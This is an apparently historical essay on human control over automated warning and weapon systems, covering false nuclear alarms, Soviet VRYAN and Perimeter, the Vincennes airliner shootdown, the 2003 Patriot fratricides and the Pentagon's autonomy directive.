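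By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Brzezinski had been a minute away from waking Carter when he heard that other sensors showed nothing. Gates had the story from Brzezinski, and it is hard to reconcile with Brown's report that officers doubted the attack almost at once. One explanation is that the doubts moved up the chain of command more slowly than the alarm.

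Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But NORAD had seen the danger beforehand and asked for a separate computer for testing, a request that failed for lack of funds. After the alarms it got a separate test site. In its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO, Congress's auditors, expected the site to prevent a repetition.

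In 1987, a NATO workshop in Bavaria was still discussing training officers by simulation on the same computers they would use in war. Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, went there to argue against it, as he described in *My life as a NATO collaborator* (1989). He feared that an officer might one day be wrong about whether the machine was in simulation mode. He also noted that programmers usually take less care over simulation software, because its failures normally do no harm.

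### June 1980: a chip that typed the number 2

The next alarms came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts so that they could see their lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, soon afterwards 200, and a few minutes later 2,020 missiles from the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's own screen showed no attack because its data took another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

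Within minutes, officers at every post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give the officers' three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the screens at different posts showed different things. The officers caught the error collectively, because those in different places could compare their screens.

The forces reacted anyway. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack, and in less than two minutes crews were on their way to start their aircraft's engines. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered precautions, so the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

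Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. SAC's crews restarted their engines, although everyone had reason to expect bad data, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. An officer was at the console on both days but, under those instructions, had nothing to decide. SAC afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data.

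Hart and Goldwater defended the early alert as prudent, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape and starting engines commits nobody to an attack. This is a fair defence, and many further orders stood between a running engine and a bomb. They also concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the error. It did, but the error was easy to spot because the sensors showed no attack and the numbers made no sense. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise near Japan had launched four real missiles, and the path of one looked threatening enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches during the false warning.

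Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also warned that officers who have seen many false alarms may ignore a real one. Engineers were never completely certain of the cause, because the suspect chip did not fail again when they tested it.

### September 1983: Petrov's report

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

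Yury Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, also described the alarm publicly in the 1990s, but Petrov's own account is the only source for his reasoning. He told interviewers that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. He also said that his superiors had reprimanded him for leaving the log blank during the alarm, so a written record of his thinking at the time is unlikely to be found.

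Petrov could not launch anything, and no one can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. They might well have waited for radar to confirm it. The popular claim that he saved the world therefore goes beyond the evidence. His reasoning is still impressive because he used knowledge the computer lacked about why and how a country would attack.

The computer scientist Henry Thompson wrote about surprises like sunlight on clouds in an essay of the period, *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. It began with the American radar in Greenland that mistook the rising moon for an attack in 1960. Officers took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that there was no attack. Like Ornstein and his colleagues, Thompson argued that designers cannot foresee or test every situation, even with reliable hardware and correct programs. He concluded that an expert system could never safely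 control launch on warning.

The 1983 alarm fits this argument well, but the American alarms do not, because one came from a broken chip and the other from test data in the wrong place.

### VRYAN: a number for the risk of attack

Petrov's superiors were already expecting an American attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). The KGB called the effort RYaN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Its officers abroad watched for signs of preparation from a list, and analysts in Moscow used a computer model to compare the two sides' strength.

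The best description of the model is in a secret review that a US presidential advisory board completed in 1990. According to the review, the KGB fed the computer some 40,000 weighted facts about military, economic and political strength. The United States always scored 100. The Soviet Union considered itself safe at 60 or more and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to about 45.

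The arithmetic of such a score is simple:

*Score* = 100 × (Soviet weighted total) ÷ (American weighted total)

With invented totals of 450 points for the Soviet Union and 1,000 for the United States, the score is 45. If the United States then deploys new missiles in Europe and analysts give them 150 points, the American total rises to 1,150 and the score drops to 39, below the danger line. This happens even though the Soviet Union has lost nothing and the United States may not intend to attack. If the analysts had given the same missiles 100 points, the score would have stayed just above the line.

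VRYAN was not connected to any weapon, but it could have influenced a decision to use one, because a falling score looks like an objective measurement even though it depends on thousands of weights that somebody chose. The score also measured strength, which is poor evidence of intent. The reports from abroad were unreliable too. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in.

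In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Another National Security Archive collection shows that the exercise's new release procedures matched signs on the KGB's list, as did slips of the tongue in which participants called bomber flights "strikes". The Soviet Union raised its forces' readiness and suspended air traffic during the exercise, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). It is unknown how much VRYAN's score contributed to Soviet fears. Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, and the National Security Archive's documents suggest that some were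 more afraid than others.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners also worried that an American strike could kill the leadership before it was able to order retaliation. They built Perimeter, a system for launching the missiles anyway. Its outline comes from the National Security Archive's 2012 account and from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which relies partly on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on it:

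1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the high command switches the system on. This gives permission in advance for a strike that may never be needed.
2. **Sensors.** Instruments look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. **Silence.** The system checks whether it can still reach the political and military leaders.
4. **The crew.** If there have been explosions and the leaders do not respond, a few officers in a deep bunker have the authority to act.
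5. **Command rockets.** The officers launch rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these fly across the country, they send launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

Perimeter therefore combined preauthorization with a human decision. Planners had already set the targets, and a single act by the crew would have launched a large part of the arsenal. Because everyone above them would have been silent, the crew could not have asked anyone whether the explosions were real. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, was uneasy that the system put launch orders "in the hands of a few, with so much automation".

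In one respect, though, Perimeter was safer than launch on warning, because it waited for explosions, which are harder to mistake than a signal on a screen. Leaders who trusted it could also ignore a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they died.

Hoffman reports that the designers considered a version in which a computer would have given the order instead of the bunker crew, and that the Soviet side rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that he had worked on such a design and that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had turned it down. The accounts support each other, and the decision makes sense because a system meant to act after an attack gains little by saving the few minutes the crew would need. The design was probably rejected, but this is not established. Both accounts rest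 on memories recorded after the Cold War, from men with an interest in seeming responsible, and no Soviet document recording the decision is public.

### Clifford Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Reagan's secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, asking the courts to rule on whether launch on warning handed the decision for war to a computer. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. A district court dismissed the case as a political matter in July 1984, and Johnson appealed.

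According to the transcript of the July 1985 hearing in the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that a launch based on a warning would start a war in peacetime, although only Congress can declare war. She also argued that it would delegate the president's power as commander in chief to a computer. Brisson conceded that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but said nothing could fix the second. Her case covered only retaliatory missiles, not missile defence.

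John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether courts should consider launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He argued that Congress had approved the capability by funding it, but one judge objected that funding something is not the same as approving it. Another judge thought the ability to respond quickly would itself deter an attack.

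The judges also pressed Brisson on whether the capability existed yet, and her answers were unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the court rejected the appeal that November because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts do not give advisory opinions. The war plans that could have supplied some evidence were secret. Records released since then show that planners had already included the option in those plans, but they do not show that planners had given a computer the power to use it.

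Johnson sued again, this time emphasizing that "error-prone" computers made it more likely that missiles would be launched before a person had confirmed an attack. A district court again called the question political and dismissed the case. In *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, but because Johnson had no standing. It found that the harm he feared was speculative and shared by everyone else, and that his expertise in computers did not give him a personal stake. On that reasoning, hardly anyone could bring such a case. The court expressly left open whether the question was political and did not consider whether launch on warning was constitutional.

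The formal procedure required an order from the president, so Johnson's claim that a computer would decide did not describe it well. The claim was closer to what a president could do in six minutes with no other information. Like Weizenbaum, Borenstein thought that officers who always follow a computer's advice close the loop "almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

### Promises of human control since 2022

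Several governments have since promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The United States, Britain and France also made a similar joint statement for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined none of these statements. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025.

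The American wording of 2022 goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi because it covers "informing" a decision. All the errors of 1979 to 1983 arose at that stage. A government could honour the 2024 statement and still let software alone determine whether an attack was under way, as long as a president then gave the order. None of the promises sets a minimum time for the person to decide or requires that they be able to check the warning against a second source.

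In 2023, members of Congress proposed a binding rule against using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The bill, which would have restricted funding much as the 1987 law on missile defence had, did not pass. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 instead declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Unlike the bill, this provision is a statement of policy, and it concerns what happens after the president has decided.

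Other proposals would restrict the president rather than the computer. The law professor Dakota Rudesill notes in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* that a president can order a nuclear attack at any time without anyone else's agreement. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have limited the first use of nuclear weapons or ruled it out. Rudesill proposed a statute requiring senior officials to review the options before a nuclear strike. He made an exception for an enemy nuclear attack that has begun or is imminent, when there may be no time for a review, but a president acting on a false warning would believe that the exception applied.

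## Weapons fielded in the 1980s that could fire automatically

While DARPA was paying for computers that would advise people, the US armed forces already had defensive weapons that could pick a target and shoot at it by themselves. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, and Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles, protected the Navy's ships. The Army's Patriot missiles protected bases and troops. People decided when to switch on the automatic modes, and often left them off. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner with the captain's approval. In 2003 Patriot batteries operating in a largely automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft.

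### Automatic modes at sea and on land

Phalanx is a gun that defends a warship against missiles the ship's other weapons have missed. In automatic mode, its radar finds an approaching object, and its computer determines whether the object is a threat, aims the gun and fires. The crew can leave the gun in automatic mode but stop it from firing by switching on "hold fire". On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes had one of its two Phalanx guns set this way and the other out of order, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The airliner that the ship shot down that day never came close enough for the gun to be used.

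Aegis followed rules that the ship's officers had prepared in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. The Vincennes was running several that morning. One made the system query the identification transponders of aircraft around the ship once a minute. Another labelled an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Others alerted the crew to aircraft approaching within set distances. The Pentagon deleted parts of the list before publishing it, so the published version does not show whether the ship also had a rule for launching missiles automatically. The captain's standing orders allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons.

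In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only if an operator authorized the engagement (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it (a human on the loop). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, the missile defence system of the 1970s. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Safeguard's logic for deciding when to engage. Safeguard's designers had built that logic for a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would be a warhead, but Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and airliners.

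When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. The system had the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Only the written instruction kept a person in the loop, and commanders could change it without altering the weapon. They changed it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic operation. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, though no battery shot one down. He thinks the Army left the war with too much confidence in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on it, but he did not persuade the officials he approached.

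### A weapon that looked for its own target

The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead, searches for a target, whereas Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot respond to approaching objects. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) dates the Harpy's deployment to the late 1980s. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there until it detects a suitable radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes.

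A Harpy crew chooses the area, the time and the kind of signal to attack, but not the particular radar. The launch therefore preauthorizes the attack, and the human is out of the loop while it happens. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI in warfare, groups Harpy-type weapons with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot because all of them can select and engage targets under defined conditions. But a ship's captain can see what is happening nearby and switch Phalanx off, whereas a Harpy crew may be far away when the drone finds a target.

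Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that older weapons like this behave predictably because they follow simple tracking functions, unlike weapons that use modern AI. This is a fair description of the drone, which will attack a radar and ignore a bus. But the drone's predictable behaviour does not make the result of an attack predictable. If the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital after the launch, the drone will still attack the radar, as it was designed to.

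### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes arrived in the Persian Gulf in May 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, to help protect merchant shipping. On the morning of 3 July its helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. The cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. Four minutes after the ships opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was 27 minutes late and had 290 people on board.

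Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Iranian time | What the ship's computer recorded | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | About 40 miles away at 4,000 feet | The crew began radio warnings |
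| 10:20 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, sending a code that civilian aircraft use | The identification supervisor reported a military code, and the crew began calling the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | The ship told the regional commander it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; he agreed, but told it to warn the aircraft first |
| 10:22 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers III, decided to wait |
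| 10:23 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet, still climbing | From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | Between 12 and 10 miles away, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles left the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The computer's record was accurate throughout. The airliner climbed steadily at an ordinary speed, inside its airway, and sent the same civilian code from take-off until the missile struck. The computer did not identify the type of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do that. An operator applied the label "assumed enemy" under a standing order from the regional command to label every aircraft coming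 from Iran this way. The ship's automatic rule did not produce the label, because it covered only very high and very fast aircraft. After the disaster, the general in charge of US forces in the region had the order corrected.

Several people had to act before the ship could launch a missile. One operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the software refused each time because the officer coordinating air defence had not authorized the engagement. That officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, kept pressing the wrong buttons. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The other operator then confirmed the order aloud and pressed a final button. These steps protected well against an accidental launch, but none of them tested whether the target was hostile.

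The regional commander's agreement was also a weak check. He was in Bahrain without usable live data from the ship and knew only what its crew had told him by radio, so his approval rested on the same mistaken report as the first approval. In the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, officers in different places had caught the error by comparing their screens.

### How an airliner became a fighter

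The identification supervisor had seen a real code, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but it came from the wrong aircraft. Aegis matched transponder replies to particular aircraft automatically, but he was also using a separate device that sent transponder queries to a chosen area and did not follow the selected aircraft. He had set it to cover Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off, and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the runway could have replied.

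The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. Investigators also thought he might have mistaken range for altitude on his display, since the range was falling. Other members of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through about that height, but half a minute after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

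People can make this sort of mistake without a computer. A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article compared the case with a 1939 incident in which British Spitfire pilots shot down Hurricanes from their own air force. False radar returns had led the pilots to expect a large German formation, and they mistook the Hurricanes for German fighters.

But stress cannot be the whole explanation, because the Navy built the ship's control room for use in battle. The large screens in front of Rogers could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. His own screen was showing the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger, so he depended on what his air-defence adviser told him. The adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because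 I reacted to people". Checking it would have taken a second or two, during which the airliner would have flown about a fifth of a mile.

Track numbers may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, then changed to 4131 because another American ship had reported it under that number. Three minutes later, a British ship's data link gave 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots. Crew members later recalled the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, though it was doing about 380. Investigators found that the data link had not confused the two aircraft. An operator could still have used the old number by mistake, but the similar speeds may also be a coincidence.

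*Machine Failing* (2024), whose cases include both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses, puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. It argues that accidents can begin with a disconnect between the people who write software and those who use it in the field. The missing altitude display fits this argument, as does the investigation's remark that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, not for a narrow gulf crossed by more than a thousand commercial flights a week.

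Rogers's orders encouraged him to treat an aircraft as a threat when in doubt. In May 1987 an Iraqi plane had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Pentagon then clarified its rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire, to stress that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. They had to identify an aircraft positively before firing, unless it showed hostile intent. Local orders also warned that the most serious danger was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment, so behaving like an airliner was little evidence that an aircraft was harmless.

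The airliner was also unlikely to answer the radio. The crew sent five warnings on a military frequency and four on a civilian distress frequency, which the pilot was probably not monitoring because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the crew also got permission to point a fire-control radar at it, which local orders listed as a way to warn aircraft. The data tapes show that the system did not assign a radar until after Rogers had turned the firing key. Assigning one earlier would probably have made no difference, because airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect fire-control radar.

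The military's reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his computers. The regional commander-in-chief, General George Crist, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that correcting any one error would have changed the decision, since Rogers was fighting gunboats and had perhaps four minutes' notice of the aircraft. In Crowe's view, Rogers had every right to treat it as hostile until somebody proved otherwise, and "the proof never came".

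Crowe may be right about Rogers, but his argument weakens the idea that a captain's approval protects civilians. If silence and a direct course are enough to justify firing, approval adds little to an automatic rule with the same criteria. Others judged the aircraft differently. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, decided from its path and lack of radar emissions that it was no threat, and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

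The public first heard the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had initially said the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal corridor. The tapes contradicted all three statements. When Fogarty's findings leaked that August, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the Navy had feared for the reputation of Aegis and now saw the system's operators blamed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names one of them, Commander Lustig, whom the Pentagon faulted for passing information to Rogers without adequately checking it. Crist had also reported an administrative censure of an officer, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci told him in a memo to withdraw it.

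### Patriot in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), whose task force included the SAGE designer Robert Everett, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight interceptions certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

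The batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles and to protect themselves against missiles that home in on radars. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but the software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile and the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, so the two losses amount to one in 20,500. By that measure the system hardly ever made a mistake. An operator looking at a target that Patriot had marked for attack would have seen a different picture. There were 11 such engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft:

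2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18%

Nearly one in five of the machine's target identifications was wrong, because friendly aircraft were much more common than enemy missiles. An operator who approved all 11 would still have been right nine times, and one who refused them all would have let nine missiles through. Operators therefore needed a way to tell the two aircraft from the nine missiles, which general distrust of the machine could not provide.

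The transponder system for recognizing friendly aircraft worked badly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Batteries, ships and radar planes did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to the Defense Science Board, the operating routine was largely automatic and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

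Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough by themselves to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. In the F-18 case, people more clearly tried to regain control and failed. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave officers a chance to check again before firing.

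Then radar interference made a screen show a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing several batteries from their battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile destroyed the F-18. The officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it in the rush. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

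A person had given an order without which no missile would have launched, but nobody had decided to attack. A requirement for human action can therefore fail even when everyone obeys it, if the person acting does not know what the action will do. Standby mode moved the decision to a different switch without making clear to the officer in charge what using that switch would do.

### Trusting the machine and trusting the crew

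These losses are standard examples of automation bias, the unchecked trust in a machine that Weizenbaum had expected of commanders in a hurry. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as Patriot's crews did. Kahn and colleagues trace the bias to the Army's training and procedures as well as to individual operators. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

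The Vincennes fits this pattern less well. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's bias towards the Patriot system with the Navy's bias towards people in its use of Aegis, and treat the shooting down of the airliner as a case in which distrust of automation did harm. Rogers and his adviser believed colleagues whose reports contradicted the computer. But the chain of errors began when the identification supervisor accepted a reading from another device on the ship, so the crew also put too much trust in a machine that was worse than the computer they ignored.

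An automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner. If its rule had been to fire on any aircraft that came from Iran, kept approaching and ignored warnings, it would have fired even with accurate data. A rule that took account of a civilian code and a steady climb might have spared the aircraft. Officers would have had to write either rule beforehand, and the same fear of suicide attacks would have influenced what they wrote.

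A person's approval is a useful safeguard when the person has other information to check the machine against and knows how to use it. Patriot's crews lacked much of that information, and the adviser on the Vincennes had it but did not check it. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". ARI argues that most such dangers are design problems rather than operator problems, because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot's history only partly supports this. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene, which was a design fault, but the Army could have trained its crews better and kept to its original guidance without changing the design.

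### When nobody could react in time

Defenders of automatic modes reply that requiring approval can also kill people. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. If a Phalanx operator needs four seconds to recognize the threat and press a button, the gun has one second left to destroy it. A delay endangers the ship's own crew most, and objects approaching at a missile's speed and height are rarely anything else. The crew of the Stark fired at neither the Iraqi plane nor the missiles that hit the ship. This is a strong argument for Phalanx's automatic mode, and current US policy still makes exceptions for some defences of this kind.

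Hawley accepts the argument for ballistic missiles too, because the engagement is too complex and too fast for a person to control each step. He objects to treating automatic mode as something crews can switch on and then stop thinking about. Aircraft usually allow more time, but a rule requiring human approval to fire at aircraft and allowing automatic fire at missiles would not have protected the Tornado or the F-18, because Patriot's software had already labelled both as missiles.

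## 1991 to 2026: How US rules moved to "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has governed American weapons that can choose their own targets. It requires designers to allow for human judgment, but it does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are allowed if three senior officials approve them, and some defensive weapons do not need that approval.

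### Why drones reopened the question

Most of the automatic weapons of the 1980s were meant to counter a mass attack arriving within minutes, a threat that ended with the Cold War. Armed drones then raised the question of human control in another form. In 2001 the United States began firing missiles from the Predator, a drone whose crew watched through its camera and could sit on another continent. The crew chose each target and fired, so a human was in the loop, but their control depended on a radio link that an enemy could jam. Leighty and Lane had seen the same weakness in the Army's robots in 1985. A drone that loses its link has to return to base, circle or continue its mission without the crew.

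The drones' cameras also produced more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out objects of interest in the footage and leaves people to decide what to do about them. ARI explains that older automatic weapons tracked missiles and jets against an empty sky, while the newer software can find hidden vehicles and people on the ground. DARPA's "smart weapons" of the 1980s had stalled because computers could not recognize what the weapons' cameras recorded, a problem that software was now beginning to solve. ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military reason for letting a weapon act alone, but adds that nobody can call back a jammed weapon.

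### What the directive covers

Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The department's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Both versions sort weapons mainly by who selects the target.

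An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The class includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches and can override the system. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and choose when to fire, but it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against six tanks that a drone has just spotted, but autonomous if the officer sends it to look for any tank of that model. The directive separates approval of a target from preauthorization for a class of targets, although it uses neither term.

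Applied to new weapons like those of the Cold War, the 2023 definitions give these results:

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot with a semi-automatic mode only | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot or Phalanx with an automatic mode, defending a base or a ship | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No |
| Harpy-type drone that searches for radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| Homing torpedo fired at a particular ship | Semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it likely to find only that ship | No |
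| Naval mine | Outside the directive | No |

The 2012 definition, which DefenceTalk's *Pentagon* (2012) reproduces, refers to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

### What "appropriate levels" requires

The directive's central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Readers misunderstood the directive from the start. *US killer robot policy*, from ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, disputes one account's claim that the directive promised a human would always decide when a robot kills someone. Others took the directive for a ten-year moratorium. That reading may have come from a routine clause in the original text, Department of Defense (2012),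 under which the directive would expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it.

The clause sets a requirement for how weapons are designed. It does not require anyone to approve a particular shot, and neither version defines "appropriate". An officer might exercise judgment by choosing a target, sending a weapon into an area, or setting its rules before deployment.

This flexibility is justified because a Phalanx operator may have one or two seconds to act, while a drone crew may have hours. A standard fit for the drone would prohibit Phalanx, so a single minimum that allowed both would be far too low for the drone. But without a minimum, it is very hard to show that any weapon falls short.

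The clauses around the standard are more definite than the standard itself. A weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The 2023 version adds a limit on the area of the attack. It also requires controls that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The officer whose order led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F-18 in 2003 lacked this information.

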